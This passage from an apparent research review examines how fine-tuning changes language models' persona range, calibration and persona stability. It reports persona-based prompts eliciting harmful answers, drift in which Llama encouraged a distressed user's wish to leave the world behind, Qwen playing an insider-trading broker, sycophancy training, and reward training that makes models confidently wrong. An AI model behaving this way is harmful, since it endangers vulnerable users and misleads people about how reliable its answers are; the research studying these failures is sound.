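These results suggest that reinforcement learning could widen the range of voices inside the reasoning while narrowing the final answers. A model that tries several approaches and checks them against each other should reach the same conclusion more often. For instance, if three independent approaches are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time. Parikh's one-word survey also fits this pattern, since models gave more conventional answers with reasoning turned on.

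The two Countdown experiments come close to a direct test, because both applied PPO to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The range of solutions shrank after step 50 in one, while conflict between perspectives kept growing in the other. But they were separate runs with different accuracy, and neither study measured both kinds of variety in the same model. The comparison between R1 and V3 can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1's training also included supervised stages.

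A more basic problem with treating these voices as a wider persona range is that the diversity score only compares voices within one trace. If every trace contained the same inventor and sceptic, each trace would score high, but a hundred traces would still contain only two characters. Persona range also depends on how much the characters change from one trace to the next, which this score doesn't measure.

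It is also doubtful that the judge is detecting personalities. Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four. Its overall accuracy was 73% when weighted to match the number of voices it found in the models' traces. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often the judge would find several people in one person's writing. Transcripts of individuals thinking aloud would be a better control. The researchers also compared the judge's descriptions of expertise with the debaters' biographies and found a correlation of 0.55, but the validation included no personality scores from the debaters themselves.

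A judge could easily mistake self-correction for low agreeableness and high neuroticism, the two traits on which the reasoning models' voices differed most from the ordinary assistants'. The questionnaire includes items on finding fault with others and getting nervous easily, but someone who writes "Wait, that can't be right" while checking a sum may be neither disagreeable nor anxious. The judge's profiles may also be unstable. In one place the paper describes the trial-and-error voice at step 120 as high in extraversion, and in another as less extraverted than the voice at step 40, which was already reserved.

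Kim and colleagues also strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a smaller model distilled from R1. This raised the model's Countdown accuracy from 27% to 55% and activated a wider range of personality-related features. The accuracy gain is good evidence that conversational reasoning helps the model solve puzzles. The wider range of features is less independent evidence of personalities, because language models also decided which features were personality-related, and one of those features was "informal expressions of confusion or frustration". Kim and colleagues leave open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining a discussion.

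## Calibration before and after fine-tuning

When a model gives the same answer ten times in a row, a user may take that as a sign that the answer is right. How reasonable this is depends on the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Base models come close to this in many tests, but post-trained models usually don't. Post-training also makes a model's answers less varied, so the two changes may have a common cause.

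### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an example with invented numbers for 100 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 |
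| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.12.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. This model gets 69% of its answers right, so its ECE would be zero if its confidence were 69% on every question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes this problem and a measure that avoids it, AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can become far too confident while its AUROC stays the same.

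Researchers use "confidence" for three things. Token probability is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. Stated confidence is a figure or phrase the model writes, such as "80% sure". Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, whatever the wording. If a model writes "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% and "Rome" 30%, its most likely wording has a probability of 40%, but its agreement on Paris is 70%. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly on another.

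*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why, after pretraining, the probability a model gives its most likely answer should match how often that answer is right. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability would reduce the pretraining loss, so a well-trained model shouldn't make this error. The model can only correct it if it can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed.

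In more than 650 tests on mathematics and trivia questions, with 50 samples per question, nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than other answers. This fits the explanation that calibration depends on a model being able to predict its answer in advance, which it can't do when it needs to work out a sum. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore disturb calibration even without fine-tuning.

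### From 0.02 to 0.26

OpenAI published the best-known comparison in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model 0.074. Developers rarely publish such figures now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. Most current evidence therefore comes from outside researchers who test open models.

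*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which put 22,267 trivia questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in every pair, for example from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral Nemo 12B. Each base model gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while each post-trained model gave 560 to 2,061.

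The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. One table in the paper gives the Llama base model an overall accuracy of 55.3%, but another gives 32.1% and 48.6% for the two sets of questions that make up the total, so the tables can't both be right. After post-training, accuracy falls in the first table and rises in the second, although ECE rises steeply in both. Huang and colleagues also define confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which can overstate the probability of a whole answer. If the first token of a four-token name has a probability of 0.5 and the rest are nearly certain, the mean is 0.84, but the probability of the whole name is only about 0.5.

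Multiple-choice questions avoid that difficulty because the answer is a single letter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models. For the post-trained models, it was 0.19 with the same plain text and 0.22 with their chat template. About five sixths of the increase therefore came from the change in weights and the rest from the chat template.

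The template mattered more in Huang and colleagues' trivia test. In Llama 3 8B, confident errors rose from 18 before post-training to 637 after it with the template, but only to 108 without it. Removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase in Mistral 7B, 66% in Qwen3 8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the effect, but these figures support that only for Mistral, where 51% of the increase remained without the template. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the weights, because the base models' prompts included two worked examples that the plain prompt for post-trained models left out.

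### Which stage does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues' argument also applies to supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining, but it doesn't apply to training on rewards or preferences. Among models built on Mistral 7B, they found that the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version trained with DPO, which was badly overconfident.

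Huang and colleagues counted confident errors at each stage of Tülu 3 8B's training and found 63 in the base model, 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. DPO and RLVR each added more confident errors than supervised fine-tuning did, although most of the loss of variety in repeated answers came from supervised fine-tuning. The entropy of the first token also fell most during supervised fine-tuning, by 0.81 nats, compared with 0.67 for DPO and 0.21 for RLVR. These results are compatible because, when a model's probabilities are already high, a small further rise can move many answers past the 95% threshold.

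The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows how rewarding right answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model can't tell apart the questions in a large group. Its first choice is right on 70% of them and its second choice on the other 30%, and it gives the two answers in those proportions. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the first choice earns 0.4 more on average. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the 7:3 odds by e^(0.4/β) = e⁴, about 55, so the model gives its first choice 99.2% of the time. Accuracy rises from 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) to 70%, but the model's confidence in its first choice is now 29 points too high. Always giving the likelier answer earns the most reward, so the model's probabilities stop being estimates of how likely each answer is to be right.

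Preference training can have a similar effect. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers grows, so longer training keeps widening that gap. When Huang and colleagues gave Mistral 7B ten passes of DPO over the same data, ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Capping the gap kept accuracy at 47.6% and limited the final ECE to 0.363. Reward models affect stated confidence more directly, because they often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct (Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues).

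### When reinforcement learning changes little

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 AIME competition. The model's average confidence rose from 0.88 to more than 0.98. Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall during such training just because accuracy improves, so they also used a version that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

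Two other experiments with GRPO found little or no harm to calibration. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, further trained Qwen3 4B on seven kinds of task, using the same data for each method. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3 8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt.

| Experiment | Further training | ECE before | ECE after |
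|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | GRPO | 0.163 | 0.135 |
| Xie and colleagues | DPO | 0.163 | 0.117 |
| Xie and colleagues | SFT | 0.163 | 0.034 |
| Sahoo | GRPO, rewarding agreement | 0.097 | 0.103 |

Xie and colleagues started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so most of the harm to its calibration may have happened before their experiment. GRPO also raised average accuracy by 2.4 points, while ECE fell by 2.8 points. If confidence stayed about the same, greater accuracy accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. They trained the model on the same kinds of task they tested it on, and the training data included questions about whether its own answers were correct. Ma and colleagues' model had no such training during GRPO.

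Sahoo calls the starting model "base", but also attributes its resistance to planted answers to instruction tuning, so the model had probably already been trained as an assistant. The 0.006 change in ECE was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the starting ECE ran from 0.075 to 0.126, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Training was also short, with a fairly strong KL penalty.

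Neither experiment started from a base model, so these results are consistent with the large rise in ECE between base models and assistants. They show that more reinforcement learning doesn't always increase ECE further. Supervised fine-tuning on labelled answers and on the model's own correct solutions nearly eliminated ECE and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, which shows that overconfidence is reversible, at least on familiar tasks.

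### Ten samples and one answer

Agreement among a model's sampled answers is attractive as a measure of confidence because it requires no access to the model's probabilities. To test how post-training affects agreement, Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from both the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 14B. A program put answers in the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The base model's ten answers formed 9.26 clusters on average, and the post-trained model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained model.

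The earlier example of a reward for being right shows why agreement between samples stops being a good sign of knowledge after training. We can add a second group of questions, on which the model's first choice is right 95% of the time. Before training, ten samples all give the first choice on 60% of the questions in this group but on only 3% of those in the 70% group, so unanimous agreement is good evidence that the model knows the answer. At the optimum with β = 0.1, these figures rise to nearly 100% and to 92%, so unanimous agreement barely helps to tell which group a question belongs to.

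The token probabilities in this example still differ, at 99.999% and 99.2%, but ten samples are far too few to reveal the difference. Liu found a small difference of this kind in practice. On questions where all ten answers fell into one cluster, agreement had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every question got the same score. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.603, better than chance but not good enough to rely on.

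The drop from 9.26 clusters to 3.58 exaggerates the general effect. Liu stopped each answer at 40 tokens, and longer answers can differ more in wording. On a subset of 50 questions, the post-trained model's answers formed 3.02 clusters at 40 tokens and 8.30 at 200. Even at 200 tokens, 8% of questions produced a single cluster, compared with about none for the base model. Grouping answers by character pairs can also put two answers with the same meaning in different clusters. When Liu grouped the answers to all 790 questions by embeddings instead, the post-trained model produced a single cluster on 79% of questions rather than 40%.

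Other models changed much less. In the Zephyr models, built on Mistral 7B, the average number of clusters fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.01 after DPO. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO because the share of single-cluster questions rose most at that stage, but the two stages reduced the average number of clusters by almost the same amount. In Tülu 3, the average fell only from 9.46 in the base model to 9.31 in the final model. Anyone using agreement as a warning sign should therefore test it on the model in question.

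### Fewer speakers or sharper probabilities

The loss of calibration after fine-tuning could be a form of persona narrowing. If 40% of the people likely to answer a question about a popular myth believe it, a base model should repeat the myth 40% of the time. Post-training might remove the personas that believe the myth and leave only the well-informed Assistant.

This would make the model more certain without making it overconfident. If the Assistant always gives the true answer, confidence and accuracy both rise to 100%, and calibration on that question is perfect. The mixture of speakers also can't explain much of a base model's uncertainty about obscure facts. Nearly everyone who writes down the director of a little-known film gives the same name, but a model that hasn't learned the name spreads its probability over several. This uncertainty is variation within a persona in the earlier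 split of entropy. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common for subjects with low to moderate Wikipedia page views, where ignorance should matter more than differences between speakers.

These errors are better explained by which persona post-training selects than by how many personas it leaves. The Assistant is a character who usually has the answer, and people who have the answer tend to give it without hesitation. A model that has learned to answer this way will be confident and wrong when it hasn't learned the relevant fact.

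Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They showed each post-trained model a question with one of its four possible answers and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn or in the user's. All six models were more confident when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the models stated a percentage, and 27 points when they used phrases such as "very high". Moving the answer into the user's turn reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how confidence was measured.

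The researchers supplied all of these answers, and three quarters were wrong, so the effect depends on whose turn the answer is in rather than on who chose it. Sharpening that applied equally in all contexts wouldn't produce this difference. But as with G. and Lindsey's finding that entropy is lower in the Assistant's turns, the cause doesn't have to be a confident character. Responses in fine-tuning data are mostly correct, so a model could learn that text in the assistant's turn tends to be right.

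### Recalibration by temperature

Researchers can test the sharpening hypothesis by trying to reverse the sharpening with temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If fine-tuning raised all the base model's probabilities to the power α, setting T = α would restore them exactly. Researchers choose T using questions with known answers, then measure ECE on new ones. A single temperature should work for every kind of question if the cause is uniform sharpening, but not if fine-tuning changed the probabilities much more for some questions than for others.

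A model trained on reward can also pass this test. Suppose a calibrated model answers three groups of two-option questions, and its first choice is right 60% of the time in the first group, 70% in the second and 90% in the third. At the optimum of reward training with β = 0.1, its confidence rises to 92%, 99.2% and 99.996%. A temperature of 5.5 brings these back to 61%, 71% and 86%, close to the original figures. Passing the test would therefore show that the model is still more confident about what it has learned well than about what it hasn't, but it wouldn't show what kind of training raised its confidence.

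The available results partly fit sharpening. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a test in which temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.218 to 0.041, so adjusting a single number corrected most of the error. Some of Xie and colleagues' results also look like sharpening. In one experiment, their starting model looked up a trivia question whenever its confidence in its first answer was below a chosen threshold. It looked up 25% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 31% at 0.9, so only about 6% of its answers had a confidence between those values. GRPO left the average AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.809 compared with 0.806, as sharpening would. DPO lowered it to 0.785, which sharpening alone doesn't explain well.

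Huang and colleagues found that the network retains much of its internal information about errors after DPO training. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish confident right answers from confident wrong ones using a middle layer of Mistral 7B. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.75 before DPO and 0.77 after ten passes, even though the model's outputs had become much more overconfident.

Other work suggests that one temperature isn't always enough. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes models whose calibration can be restored from models that further fine-tuning has pushed past the point where it can be, and adds a calibration term to the training loss for the latter. *DiCal* (2026) assumes that post-training changes the relation between confidence and correctness by a different amount for each question. If so, no single temperature could fit every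 question.

Temperature scaling can't change a probability of exactly 1.0, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini returned this probability on 45.7% of MMLU questions. A more flexible correction brought the average ECE below 0.05 on most benchmarks, but any correction based only on this probability has to give all those answers the same confidence. ECE can therefore be low after recalibration even though, for nearly half the questions, the model's probability doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check.

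Temperature scaling could also distinguish between the explanations more directly. Researchers could choose T on obscure facts, where speakers would agree but the model often lacks the information, and apply it to popular myths, where speakers differ. Under uniform sharpening, the same temperature should restore the base model's probabilities on both. If post-training instead removed the speakers who believe the myths, the fine-tuned model's probability for the true answers should stay well above the base model's even after the correction. Researchers could also test whether the role matters by moving an answer between the user's turn and the assistant's, since the same temperature should work in both places under uniform sharpening.

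## How firmly the default persona holds

A model that starts every conversation as the Assistant may still leave that persona after a few emotional messages. Persona consistency is how reliably a model expresses the same traits despite changes that shouldn't affect them, such as a reworded question or a longer conversation.

Researchers test whether a model answers consistently by asking the same question in many forms. *CAPE* (2025) varies the temperature, the wording and order of the answer options, the instructions, and the phrasing of each item, with three versions of each.

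Researchers measure consistency across turns by repeating the same questions during a conversation. *SPASM* (2026) asks about a speaker's concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation starts and again at later points. Its drift score is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the first answer and the later one. Like other embedding scores, it may miss a reversal of opinion.

Testing consistency across tasks means comparing a model's behaviour in different situations, or comparing its behaviour with its description of itself. For example, a model that describes itself as cautious shouldn't bet heavily in a card game.

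### Repeating the questionnaire

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The questionnaires covered self-regulation and the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each model answered every item 27 times, under three system prompts and three temperatures.

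After post-training, scores varied significantly less for every trait except agreeableness. The size of the drop is unclear because the paper gives it as 40% to 45% in the text and 60% to 66% in a figure caption. The tuned models also described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic.

A narrower default would make the scores steadier, but so would sharper probabilities over the numbers 1 to 5, whichever persona is answering. The base models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the comparison doesn't separate the stages of post-training. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) includes a result that does so for one model, Tulu2-7B. Instruction tuning raised its agreeableness score by 22.9 points, and preference tuning then changed its traits very little.

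Post-trained models still answer personality questionnaires inconsistently. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave 25 open models two standard questionnaires with the questions in 250 different orders, and also tried 100 paraphrased versions. They set the temperature to 0 in most tests, so the variation came from the prompts. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

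That is fairly modest variation. A model that gave its usual answer to an item 90% of the time and an answer one point higher 10% of the time would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from shifts of this size. Their other results are more surprising. Written reasoning made the ratings more variable, although it made most models more certain of each individual answer. Keeping the earlier questions in the conversation made models under 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger models more consistent.

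A steady score may not reflect a trait at all. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 instruction-tuned models with 20,993 people on a questionnaire of 300 items. Some of its neuroticism items are worded so that agreement means high neuroticism ("I worry about things"), and others so that agreement means low neuroticism ("I keep my cool"). If F and R are the average answers to these two sorts of item, on a scale with midpoint 3, then

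trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A calm person might average 2 on the worry items and 4 on the calm ones, which gives a trait score of 2 and a bias of 0. A model that agrees with both kinds of item, averaging 4 on each, has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only worry items would wrongly score that model as neurotic.

People with high F tended to have low R, with a correlation of −0.82 for neuroticism, while the correlation among the models was +0.68. Across the five traits, this bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item.

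Models could have traits and still produce these shares. If all assistants had nearly the same personality, as they would with a common Assistant persona, the bias would account for most of the remaining differences between them. The models' estimated traits did cluster, but near the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many models express little personality on these items. A questionnaire must balance the two kinds of wording to show that a default persona is stable.

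Han and colleagues also tested whether self-descriptions predict behaviour. Twelve instruction-tuned models did five tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether the model gives way to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance.

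Part of that failure was to be expected. The analysis checks whether runs of the same model with higher trait scores also show more of some behaviour, but a perfectly stable persona would have the same score in every run, so its score couldn't correlate with behaviour. A second experiment avoids this problem by telling models to be agreeable. This greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no consistent effect on how often they gave way to the user. So a model's account of its persona is weak evidence of what it will do.

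### Mapping the Assistant

Researchers can measure a model's internal activations instead of relying on its self-descriptions. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that trait estimates taken from activations vary less across rewordings than questionnaire scores do. *The Assistant Axis* uses activations to map many personas and locate the default among them in three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

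The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, which ranged from *evaluator* and *reviewer* to *ghost*, *bard* and *hive*. They combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They chose questions that would draw out character, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. The model also answered the questions without a role, for another 1,200 responses.

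A judge model then labeled each response as full role play, partial role play (the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's attributes), or no role play. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations in a middle layer over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role play, and dropped any group with fewer than ten responses. This left 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

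Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. The first 4 components accounted for 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, the first 8 in Qwen and the first 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for vectors with thousands of dimensions, so the roles differ mostly in a few broad ways. However, these counts depend on the list of roles, which another language model helped to write. On ordinary chat responses, the components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations, and the rest probably concerns content and syntax.

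The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical and theatrical characters lie at one end, and evaluators, analysts and consultants lie at the other. The default persona is close to the second end, and this is the only one of the ten components the researchers checked on which it is extreme. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the nearest extreme on the first component and 0.27 to 0.50 on the other nine.

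Because partial role play counts as a separate vector, the first component may partly reflect whether a response mentions being an AI. The researchers prefer a simpler measure, the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all fully played roles. It points in much the same direction as the first component.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing. When pushed away from the Assistant, Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo instead of saying that Alibaba had developed it. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, poetic speech. Pushing the models towards the Assistant made them less willing to go along with prompts that assign a harmful persona. Without any push, these prompts got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with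 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked plainly. A single prompt is therefore often enough to move a model out of its default persona.

Much of this map seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers ran the post-trained Gemma's responses through its base model and repeated the analysis, the first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. But the post-trained model had written all of that text, and two closely related networks could easily represent the same words in the same way. The result doesn't show how the base model organises personas in its own writing, which might be different, since G. and Lindsey's directions for uncertainty differed substantially between a base model and its tuned version.

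Another experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers took the axis from post-trained models and added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The base models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. The axis was therefore already associated with something like helpfulness before post-training.

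### Persona drift

Persona drift is movement away from the default persona during a conversation. To measure it, the researchers had three frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. They tracked the target model's position on the Assistant Axis throughout these conversations.

The models stayed close to the default persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users worked through emotional troubles, as in therapy, or discussed whether AI systems are self-aware. They tended to be far from the default after users demanded an account of the model's inner experience, revealed vulnerability or asked for a specific authorial voice, and close to it after users requested checklists, technical explanations or edits.

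The latest message affects a model's position on the axis more than gradual drift does. Its content predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous position. In one conversation, Qwen accepted the role of an information broker who arranges insider trading, but returned to the Assistant's range after several requests for ordinary explanations. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time.

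Drifting away from the Assistant can lead a model to give harmful answers. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted and encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Across 2,750 opening turns with assigned roles, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers on the next turn. The character also matters, since *demon* gave more harmful answers than *angel* even though both lie about equally far from the Assistant. Preventing activations from falling below a typical level on the axis kept the models steadier in conversations like Llama's and cut harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

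Personas that a developer assigns also fade. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models instructed to be cold became warmer over the conversation, and sarcastic ones became less hostile. Both changes were towards each model's usual manner. Models playing another persona thus seem to drift towards their default, even though emotional or philosophical conversations can move them away from it.

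Asking a model about itself is a poor way to detect changes in its persona. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with strongly marked personas rated themselves almost the same at turn 18 as at turn 6, while observers' ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format. Trait scores can also depend on the setting. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found reproducible scores under neutral conditions, but in AutoGen, a framework for building agents, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points when the scenario moved to certain locations.

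### Unused personas

These results show that post-training can narrow a model's behaviour without removing its other personas. The network still represents hundreds of roles in distinguishable ways, and prompts, conversations or direct changes to its activations can bring many of them out.

Post-training may still have removed some personas. The map includes only roles that the model successfully played at least ten times, so any persona that post-training had erased would be missing. Even with a distinct vector for a role, a model may play the role poorly or fail to adopt an opposing opinion on request, an ability that one-sided training can greatly reduce.

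Kumar and colleagues give an example of a persona that is present but hard to elicit. They sampled six replies from the final Olmo 3 7B model for each situation that called for a constructive challenge, and at least one reply contained such a challenge in only 7.9% of those situations. Guidance based on a human reply raised this to about 22% in a smaller matched set. Simple classifiers could also predict the suitable approach from the model's activations more often than the model used that approach in its replies. The activations therefore contained some information about when to challenge people that the replies rarely reflected.

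The evidence from the Assistant Axis is also limited to three models, none of them at the frontier and none using written reasoning. The method assumes that a persona corresponds to a linear direction in activation space, which the researchers think is probably wrong for parts of the Assistant. Most importantly, it compares finished models with base models at best, so it can't show whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning put the default persona where it is.

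### Persona vectors and the stages of training

Persona vectors can help with that last problem, because researchers can apply the same one after each stage of training. A persona vector is a direction for a single trait. To find one, they prompt a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and subtract the average activations:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation with its opposite)

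Projecting later activations onto v measures how strongly the trait is present, and adding a multiple of v while the model writes strengthens the trait. Developers can use the projection to check whether fine-tuning has shifted the default persona in an unintended direction.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas from many checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could make the finished assistant express the traits. This is stronger evidence that personas survive post-training than the Gemma comparison, because the vectors came from text the base model had written itself.

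The researchers then applied vectors from the base model to the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions. SFT weakened the effect only for the impolite persona, and it even seemed to strengthen the evil vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this increase to vectors being easier to extract from tuned models, but that can't explain it in this test because all the vectors came from the base model. DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors, and RLVR reduced the effects only slightly further.

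These figures measure how far a fixed push moves a model towards a trait, so they show how strongly the model resists leaving its default persona, not how narrow that persona is. On that reading, preference training did more than SFT to make Olmo's Assistant resist harmful personas, even though SFT removed most of the variety in its answers. Like the other Olmo comparisons, this test can't show what RLHF would have done.

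Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, offer indirect evidence on the same question. They tracked the internal activity behind two faults, endless repetition and sycophancy, during training. SFT substantially changed the set of directions in that activity, while reinforcement learning mostly kept the same directions and changed how often or how strongly the model used them. If personas behave the same way, unused ones should be easier to recover after reinforcement learning than after SFT. However, neither fault is a persona, and nobody has run that comparison.

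### Training a firmer character

Some developers deliberately strengthen the default persona through character training, which is post-training aimed at particular traits, values and manners. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 in 2024. The model wrote questions relevant to a trait, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they fit the trait.

Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the first public version of such a recipe, *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and Hubinger, 2025). Maiya and colleagues write a short constitution for each persona, train the model with DPO on pairs of responses, and then use SFT on texts in which the model reflects on its own character. The recipe includes no reinforcement learning, so a firm persona doesn't require it.

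In one of two useful tests from the same work, researchers train a classifier to recognise each persona from its writing, then tell the model to break character. The models easily dropped personas that came from a system prompt, and adding vectors to the activations worked inconsistently across models, but fine-tuned personas kept showing their traits. This test measures firmness more directly than a questionnaire does, but it covers only an explicit request to stop. A long emotional conversation might still weaken the persona.

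The other test measures which traits a model prefers. The prompt names two traits and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. A judge identifies the trait in each of 25,000 responses, and each choice counts as a win for that trait in an Elo rating, as in chess. Character training spread the ratings of about 150 traits further apart, which means the models' preferences became stronger. Different starting models also ended up with similar personas.

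Reinforcement learning can serve the same purpose. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company first used SFT to teach its model that it is Beam, a helpful assistant. It then used RL to reward the model for keeping that identity when asked about it, including when users tried to change it. A judge model scored the answers. However, identity is the easiest part of a persona to check, and a model that always gives the right name could still drift in the kinds of conversation where Qwen and Llama did.

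## Does a narrower range make a model easier to predict?

The argument that a narrower range makes a model easier to predict is that fine-tuning concentrates the model's behaviour on one persona, and a persona's traits are correlated. For example, a person who is tactful with patients is probably tactful with neighbours too. Anyone who knows the persona can therefore predict what the model will do in untested situations. If this works, a developer can learn a lot about an assistant from fairly few tests.

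Whether a narrower range makes a model easier to predict depends on what someone wants to predict. It could be the model's next answer to a prompt it has already answered many times, its answer to a reworded version of that prompt, or its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation. Fine-tuning might make one of these easier to predict and another harder.

### What low entropy guarantees

If a model's answers to a prompt have an entropy of H bits, the most likely answer has a probability of at least 2^(−H). At 0.1 bits this is 93%, so a tester who knows the most likely answer will guess the next one correctly at least 93% of the time, though this bound applies only to that exact prompt.

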